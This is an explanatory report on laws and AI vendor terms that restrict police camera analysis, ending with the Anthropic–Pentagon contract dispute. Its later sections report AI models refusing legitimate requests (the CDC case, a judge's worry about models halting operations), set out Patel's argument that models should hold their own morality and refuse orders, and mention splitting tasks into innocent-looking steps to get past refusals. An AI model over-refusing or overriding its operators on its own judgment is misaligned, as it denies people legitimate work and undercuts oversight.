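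The government announced plans for a statute on law enforcement use of biometrics on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes that the statute cover police and other public bodies, with a single independent regulator. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use face recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present. The regulator could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. A statutory code would govern the police, and a separate one would cover businesses, including shops that scan for known thieves.

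The plans are still vague. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both, welcomed them in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how to measure whether a use was necessary and proportionate, who would judge each new technology, and whether the regulator would have enough money. According to the same statement, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament as of 17 November. Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of face-recognition vans. Scotland intends to settle whether the technology is lawful before its police start using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

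### France allowed eight events and nothing else

Unlike the AI Act, which lists banned uses, the French law behind the Olympic trial lists the eight types of event the software may look for and forbids everything else. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let police and transport operators run algorithms on camera footage at large sporting, festive and cultural events that faced a risk of terrorism or serious danger to people. The software could not use face recognition or any biometric data, or link its results automatically to other databases. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, and the data-protection authority, the CNIL, supervised the trial.

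That authority expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then proposed another extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

Detectives who search recorded footage work under different rules. French police have used programs such as BriefCam, which can filter hours of video by clothing or vehicle. The CNIL examined these programs in 2024 and accepted that criminal investigators could use them if the interior ministry met the legal conditions for investigative software. It objected more strongly to their face-recognition function.

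### China's rules for everyone but the police

China's face recognition rules took effect on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and the police ministry issued the rules and enforce them. An organisation that uses face recognition needs a specific purpose and has to choose the method that affects people least. It can't make a face scan the only way to enter a building or use a service if another method would do. It generally has to keep face data on the device and must register with the authorities once it holds data on 100,000 people. The rules ban face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms.

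These are real limits on landlords, hotels and gyms. For public places, the rules require only that equipment be necessary for public security and have a visible sign, and the police largely decide what public security requires. China's 2021 privacy law applies to state bodies too, but they don't have to tell people about data processing if that would impede their official duties.

Separate regulations on public-security cameras, in force since April 2025, require organisations to keep footage for at least 30 days and to delete it after that once it has served its purpose. Most Western laws instead set a maximum retention period. Chinese law therefore limits what companies can collect for themselves while ensuring that footage is available to the police on request.

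### American states and cities

The United States has no federal statute on plate readers or police face recognition. Some states and cities have set their own rules, which vary widely.

New Hampshire has the strictest plate-reader law. Police must delete each scan within three minutes unless it matches a wanted or missing vehicle or leads to an arrest or citation. Maine and Virginia allow 21 days, and in 2025 Virginia also restricted the purposes for which police could search the scans. Flock's whole network would hold about 1.4 million scans at a time under New Hampshire's rule and 14 billion under a 21-day limit.

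California has no general time limit on storing license-plate data, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 60-day limit in 2025. But a 2015 state law lets agencies share the data only with other public agencies, which the state's attorney general interprets as California agencies only. He sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 because its police kept sharing data with forces in other states. Since 2024, Illinois has banned its police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations.

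Face recognition laws also vary by state and city. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using the technology. Maine bans most government use, but police with probable cause in a serious case can ask the FBI or the state's vehicle bureau to run a search. Montana requires a warrant for most police searches. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a company that takes their face data without consent, and they can win $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The act doesn't apply to government agencies.

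Police can get around a local ban by asking another force to do the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had done this.

### Bills in Congress

Congress came closest to acting on purchased data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a similar rule for its own agencies. California's legislature passed a broader bill against selling precise location data, but Newsom vetoed it too, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

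Senator Edward Markey and others have several times introduced a bill for a moratorium on federal use of face recognition and other remote biometrics, but it has never reached a vote.

Some newer bills deal with AI analysis itself. After a contract dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would not cover the FBI, immigration agencies or local police, which run or search most of the camera networks described earlier.

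The easiest way to pass such a rule is to attach it to the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to add guardrails to the 2027 act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had asked for safeguards on all government AI in testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Richman (2026) reports in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*.

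### What laws about faces leave out

A law that regulates only face recognition doesn't regulate searches that track people by their clothes or belongings. For example, if police want to identify a man in a purple shirt who carried a violin case through a station, software can follow the shirt and the case from camera to camera until he gets into a car. Police can then use the number plate to find the name of the car's owner.

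| Law | Face | Gait or body shape | Clothing and bags | Vehicles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, police in public places | Yes | Yes, if used to identify someone | No | No | Mostly no |
| French trial | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not on the permitted list | Only within the eight events | Only the eight events |
| China's 2025 face rules | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois biometric law, companies only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
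| Maine's face recognition law | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Virginia's plate-reader law | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| British statute, as the 2025 consultation framed it | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The worry is largely justified for clothing, which none of the laws in force in the table restricts by name. The Illinois law explicitly excludes physical descriptions such as height and hair colour from its biometric identifiers. The worry is less justified for gait, because the AI Act defines biometric identification as recognising physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish who someone is, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That definition covers a person's walk but not a jacket. Software that matches people by both clothing and build is a less clear case, and its maker could probably avoid the definition by leaving out build.

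General data-protection law narrows the gap in Europe. A record of a man in a purple shirt can be personal data if police could work out who he is, even if it doesn't include his face. EU law requires police to have a legal basis for processing personal data, set time limits for keeping it and log who looks at it. These duties restrict police much less than a ban or a requirement for a judge's approval would. The rules for private companies could become weaker. The European Commission's original package would have narrowed the definition of personal data to what the holder can reasonably link to a person, which could take a shop's log of unnamed customers outside the law. White & Case reports that the data-protection changes are still under negotiation.

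Few American states have a comparable general law for the police. The lack of such laws matters most in the United States because police there already use Flock to search by clothing.

The British government has consulted on whether a new law should cover searches that don't rely on faces, such as police searching hundreds of hours of footage for a wanted person in a particular style and colour of jacket. It also asked about software that looks for behaviour, such as someone pacing at a known suicide spot. The campaign group JUSTICE wants the law to apply to any tool that identifies, classifies, matches, monitors or makes inferences about people, whatever technology it uses. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), Liberty prefers a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. If Britain copied the Act's definitions as well as its bans, its law would also leave out searches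 based on clothing.

JUSTICE's approach is better suited to vision-language models, because one model can do all of those things and handle new queries without a new product. But the approach is too broad. A camera that counts cyclists "monitors" people, and a motion filter arguably "classifies" footage. The law would need different rules for counts that keep no record of individuals and logs that can track a person for a year.

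Some American cities, including San Francisco and Oakland, instead require their elected councils to approve each new surveillance technology, whatever it detects. However, a plain-language search feature can arrive as an update to software that a city has already bought, and officials may not think of it as new. San Francisco's voters also loosened the city's rule in 2024, letting police try new tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

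### Five kinds of rule when analysis is nearly free

*Bans.* When surveillance required people to watch, banning one technique prevented most of what it made possible. Now the same camera and chip can switch to a technique that the law doesn't mention. Bans work best when they prohibit a result, such as tracking someone who isn't suspected of a crime across a city, and also cover results that police get from somebody else.

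*Warrants.* Applying for a warrant takes the same effort however cheap analysis becomes, so requiring one restores some of the protection people had when surveillance took more work. British police run more than 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. If every search needed approval and each approval took 15 minutes, judges would spend 6,250 hours a month on them, the full-time work of about 40 judges. An exception like the EU's, for the first identification of a suspect, would avoid much of this work. Under a warrant rule, a city could still record everyone first, unless the law also required approval for recording.

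*Retention limits.* Deadlines for deleting footage used to limit how much of it could be searched, because nobody could watch it all in time. Software can now describe every frame before then. A French operator generally has to delete ordinary CCTV footage after a month, but a written log of it costs almost nothing to keep for years. A limit that applies only to "images" or "video" therefore protects people much less than it did. It also needs to cover descriptions, embeddings and movement histories, with the same deadline as the footage they came from.

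A language model could help review audit logs. At about 200 tokens per entry and Dwarkesh Patel's token price, it would cost about $230 to read all 11.4 million Flock searches that Senator Wyden's staff examined. The model could flag a pattern like the Georgia police chief's late-night searches, but it can't tell whether a plausible reason given for a search is true. Somebody outside the police force also has to receive the warnings and be able to act on them.

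*Sharing limits.* Software removes the labour that used to discourage officers from searching thousands of cameras. Limits on sharing keep a small town's cameras from becoming part of a national system. They fail when an officer runs a search as a favour for another agency, as local police did for immigration agents, so they have to cover search results as well as direct access. A state's rules for its own police also don't stop federal agencies from buying similar data from private companies.

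Of these rules, a short retention limit on everything the software produces probably restrains mass surveillance the most. It works even if the person searching is dishonest, because a police chief can't look up last year's movements once the records are deleted. It doesn't limit live alerts, so the law also has to restrict who can be put on the watchlist.

### What the police say

Police mainly argue that the technology catches dangerous people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had broken the terms of their supervision. Under the EU's rules, most of these stops would have been unlawful, and some of the seven would probably not have been arrested. In the British survey that accompanied the consultation, two in three people supported police use, though many worried about misuse and false identification.

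Officers also object that judges want evidence against a particular person before issuing a warrant, but investigators often search footage because they don't yet have a suspect. This is a fair objection to requiring a full warrant for every search, and it is the reason for the EU's exception. It is a weaker objection to requiring investigators to name a crime, a place and a time, which they usually know.

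Newsom argued in his 2025 veto message that police may not realise that plate data could solve a crime until more than 60 days have passed. This can happen when a victim comes forward late or a body lies undiscovered. A law could let police preserve records from around a known crime, but that doesn't help when nobody knew about the crime. Legislators have to weigh those cases against storing everyone else's movements, with little evidence of how common such cases are. Even New Hampshire's three-minute limit allows alerts for stolen cars, the use for which the evidence for plate readers is strongest.

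Police forces don't oppose legislation as such, and unclear rules cause them problems too. The Home Office concluded that existing law doesn't give officers enough confidence to use face recognition on a much larger scale. The trade body techUK, whose members include suppliers, also wants clear and consistent regulation. Some campaigners therefore distrust the British plans, because a statute with weak answers to Webster's questions could permit far more surveillance than the current patchwork of laws does.

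## How AI companies' terms restrict surveillance

Few statutes restrict searching video for a man in a purple shirt, but a contract can forbid it. Companies that sell access to AI models publish usage terms that list what customers may not do. A customer who breaks them can lose access. The terms can cover uses that legislators have not thought of, and they apply wherever the company sells. The company can rewrite them at any time or waive them for a particular customer.

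### What the public terms forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all restrict surveillance in their public terms. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids customers to track a person's location or communications without consent, citing facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, a rule worded much like the EU's. It also forbids face databases built without people's consent. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services forbids persistent tracking without valid consent and bars American police from using them for facial recognition.

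Most of these rules depend on consent, and people don't give consent by walking past a street camera. Read literally, the rules would forbid most of the video search described so far. The companies almost certainly don't intend that, since Google itself sells home cameras whose software describes visitors who never agreed to it. The terms also don't make clear whether keeping a written log of details such as purple shirts and violin cases counts as tracking, or whether tracking begins only when a detective searches the log.

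Governments can often get different terms. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national-security and intelligence work, which it can grant case by case. Google can make exceptions to its policy where the public benefit outweighs the harm. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. Anthropic has written separate terms for some government customers, and its terms for the Pentagon are unusually well documented because of a lawsuit.

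### The terms the Pentagon first accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for this work were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

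The surveillance ban protected only Americans, so it would not have applied if the Pentagon had used Claude to search an archive of a foreign population's phone calls, like the one Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud.

For a long time the Pentagon raised no objection. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

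### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

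Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

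Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, because the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

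Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to switch.

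### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's formal decisions, dated 3 March, relied on two separate laws. Anthropic (2026) stressed this in its appeal brief because each law sends disputes to a different court. The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
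| What they might do | sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

The two courts could both have read their statutes correctly and still reached different results, because an American company in a contract dispute fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But they also disagreed about the facts and about free speech, which the different wording of the laws doesn't explain.

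In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. The evidence contradicted the government's initial claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot change or shut down the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or read what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it.

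The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining justification was distrust of the company, which the Pentagon attributed in its own memo partly to Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin held that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had interpreted the law too broadly. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

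The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

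Lin's order makes two incidents that the government cited look like weaker evidence. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other, an overseas dispute, began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the government imposed the label, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the disputed use.

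Both courts also cited the years before the dispute but drew opposite conclusions from them. Katsas, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding while the Pentagon kept buying from it. The Pentagon even continued negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Katsas concluded that the refusal to sign, not speech, must have caused the exclusion. Lin reasoned that the restrictions had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that Hegseth first threatened to apply the label after the quarrel became public.

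The refusal and the publicity came within weeks of each other, so their timing doesn't show which mattered more. The refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but a poor one for why Hegseth ordered defence contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military, since that would do nothing to protect military systems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the 2018 law didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't address free speech. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might together justify the label. Every company's models are unpredictable, though, so by that reasoning exclusion would depend mostly on which companies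 the government distrusts.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It says in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA also criticises the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what can count as a supply chain risk, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

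The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and stops the agencies that carried out Trump's order from enforcing it.

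### What rivals agreed to, and what their employees said

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said that the contract allowed all lawful uses but not mass surveillance of Americans, and that technical safeguards would help enforce this. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken over a customer that Anthropic had lost.

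Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so any company that has signed one since then has presumably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it. Hegseth also told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A company can sign such a contract without changing its public policy, because the contract sets the rules for that customer. Someone who reads only the public terms could therefore think the company forbids a use that it has allowed.

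Some of the rivals' employees took Anthropic's side. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work at major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how AI can go wrong. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", so it did not commit their employers. The court's list of those who filed briefs includes industry trade associations, but not OpenAI or Google themselves. It has 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. The number of briefs is weak evidence about the law, but the filings show that retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians shared the concern.

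### The case for the Pentagon

An army can't depend on equipment that its supplier may withdraw in the middle of an operation. Dwarkesh Patel makes this case well in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, although he supports Anthropic and joined one of the briefs on its side. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, his satellite network, and reserving the right to cancel if he decides the military is using it in a war Congress has not authorised. No defence secretary could accept that condition, even though it sounds reasonable. Patel says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's deal too in Hegseth's place.

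Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. If his account is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company's permission. But the offer concerned exceptions to the two bans, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say in military decisions.

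The other half of the Pentagon's case is that the president and Congress should make the rules, because voters elected them and did not elect Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of a new technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also wrote the only brief for the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over which lawful uses the military may make of it.

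The technology analyst Ben Thompson went further and compared AI to nuclear weapons. He argued that if a private company had developed the bomb and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every reason to destroy that company. Patel answers that AI is more like industrialisation than a single weapon, and that governments regulated industrial weapons without taking over every factory. He adds that the Pentagon could buy from about half a dozen competitors, so it is hard to argue that national security required breaking one company.

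These arguments justify the Pentagon in switching to another supplier, and nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that it may. Amodei offered to help with the switch, and Lin's order expressly allows it. The arguments are a much weaker justification for giving the company a label that Congress designed for saboteurs, or for trying to cut it off from every defence contractor.

### The case for the company

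A company may refuse work it thinks is wrong, as a printer or an engineer may. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that, if the ruling stands, other American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that it expected the full set of measures to cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, and even a small part of that loss would hurt most suppliers.

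Anthropic also had a reason not to accept "lawful" as a sufficient limit. Much of the surveillance that AI makes practical is already legal, or at least no court has forbidden it. Examples include buying location data from brokers and Norfolk's use of plate readers, which the trial court ruled lawful. The cost of the work used to protect people in such cases, and a clause that allows every lawful use does not replace that protection.

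Governments can also interpret the law broadly. Patel's example is the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the agency used it to collect nearly every American's phone records, reasoning that all of them were relevant because some might turn out to be useful. A secret court approved the programme for years, and the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's documents in 2013. A company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no grounds to object.

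*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect some location records, so Patel overstates the gap in the law a little when he writes that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a company. But neither ruling settles whether the government may buy such data, or whether camera records are also protected.

The Pentagon's claim to democratic authority is strongest where Congress has made a decision. Congress has not voted on whether the military may run AI over bulk records of Americans, and the bills that would forbid it have not passed. Hegseth's clause would therefore have suppliers accept any use that legislators have not yet considered. Anthropic's position is also weak, because a company's bans last only as long as its owners want them, and the public has no vote on those either.

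### Rules that the supplier can't check

Even if the Pentagon had accepted both bans, Anthropic could not have checked whether it was complying. The company can't see what users type on classified systems. Claude Gov scores each request for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the scoring software can't block anything. Lin's order describes the terms for military work as a purely contractual limit, which the company can't enforce by technical means.

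A contract that outsiders can't check may still have some effect. Government lawyers read contracts, and an analyst who receives a questionable order can point to the clause. The Pentagon spent about five months trying to remove the two bans, so it probably didn't think they were worthless, although it may have cared more about the principle than about any particular use. If officials ignored the clause, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

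The phrase "mass surveillance" is also ambiguous. If an agency logs everything a city's cameras record and an analyst searches the log for one suspect, the collection covers everyone but the search covers one person, and it is unclear which determines whether the phrase applies. Patel points out that no government will describe its own programme in those words. A stricter clause would name specific acts, such as keeping searchable records of people not suspected of a crime, but it would also restrict more of the work that agencies consider routine.

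Refusals trained into a model don't depend on the company's access, so they still apply on a classified network. But the model, like a cloud provider, can't tell from a camera frame what the customer wants the description for. It can refuse an openly abusive request, such as one to list everybody who attended a march, but an agency can avoid that refusal by splitting the job into small, innocent-looking steps. Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Trained refusals are the safeguard most likely to hold on a classified system, and the military has the most reason to fear them because only they could stop a model in the middle of a mission.

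Patel still wants models to have some robust morality of their own. He cites the East German border guards who refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who disregarded a false warning of American missiles in 1983. Mass surveillance used to need many analysts, who could refuse orders, and an agency that replaced them with obedient software would lose that check. Patel admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and would rather have competing companies publish different sets of principles for their models than have the government prescribe one.

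### If one company refuses

A refusal binds only the company that makes it. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic the same day. Even if every leading company refused, an agency could download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips, where no supplier could cut off its access. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see who is running the model.

Patel's date of 2028 looks too late for simple notes on camera footage. Small open-weight models can already write such notes, though with many mistakes, and sellers offer better models at about the price he assumed. A city would need only a few racks of chips to cover its public cameras. Usage terms therefore do little to prevent basic written logs of camera footage.

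The terms probably matter more for how the log is used afterwards. Linking sightings to bank records, phone data and case files, and accurately summarizing one person's life from them, is harder than describing a picture, so the leading companies' models are likely to keep an advantage in this work for longer. Without those models, an agency would have a less reliable system, which would catch fewer of its targets but could also wrongly accuse more people.

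Patel supports the refusal anyway because he thinks that once the technology is cheap, the main protection left is the political expectation that an American government doesn't do this. A company that refuses in public, and loses money by it, strengthens that expectation. Because of the refusal, the public also learned from court records what the Pentagon had asked for and what its suppliers can and can't see.

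Other companies may have drawn the opposite lesson from the dispute. They saw a competitor lose a customer, face a presidential ban and spend most of a year in court, while the company that signed got the business. But by April the government was discussing Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, with Amodei at the White House, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. A supplier whose product the government badly wants can apparently refuse some terms and survive, but a smaller one might not, and it would be more likely to settle quietly.

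A company's refusal can also give courts and lawmakers time to act, though not much. Patel's dates suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about a year in this kind of work. Eight years passed between the Supreme Court's ruling on phone-company records and its ruling on Google's, so a year's delay would make little difference to the courts. Congress can act faster, since it could put a limit on bulk surveillance in the next defence authorisation act. Such a law would also apply when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own chips, which no company's terms can restrict.
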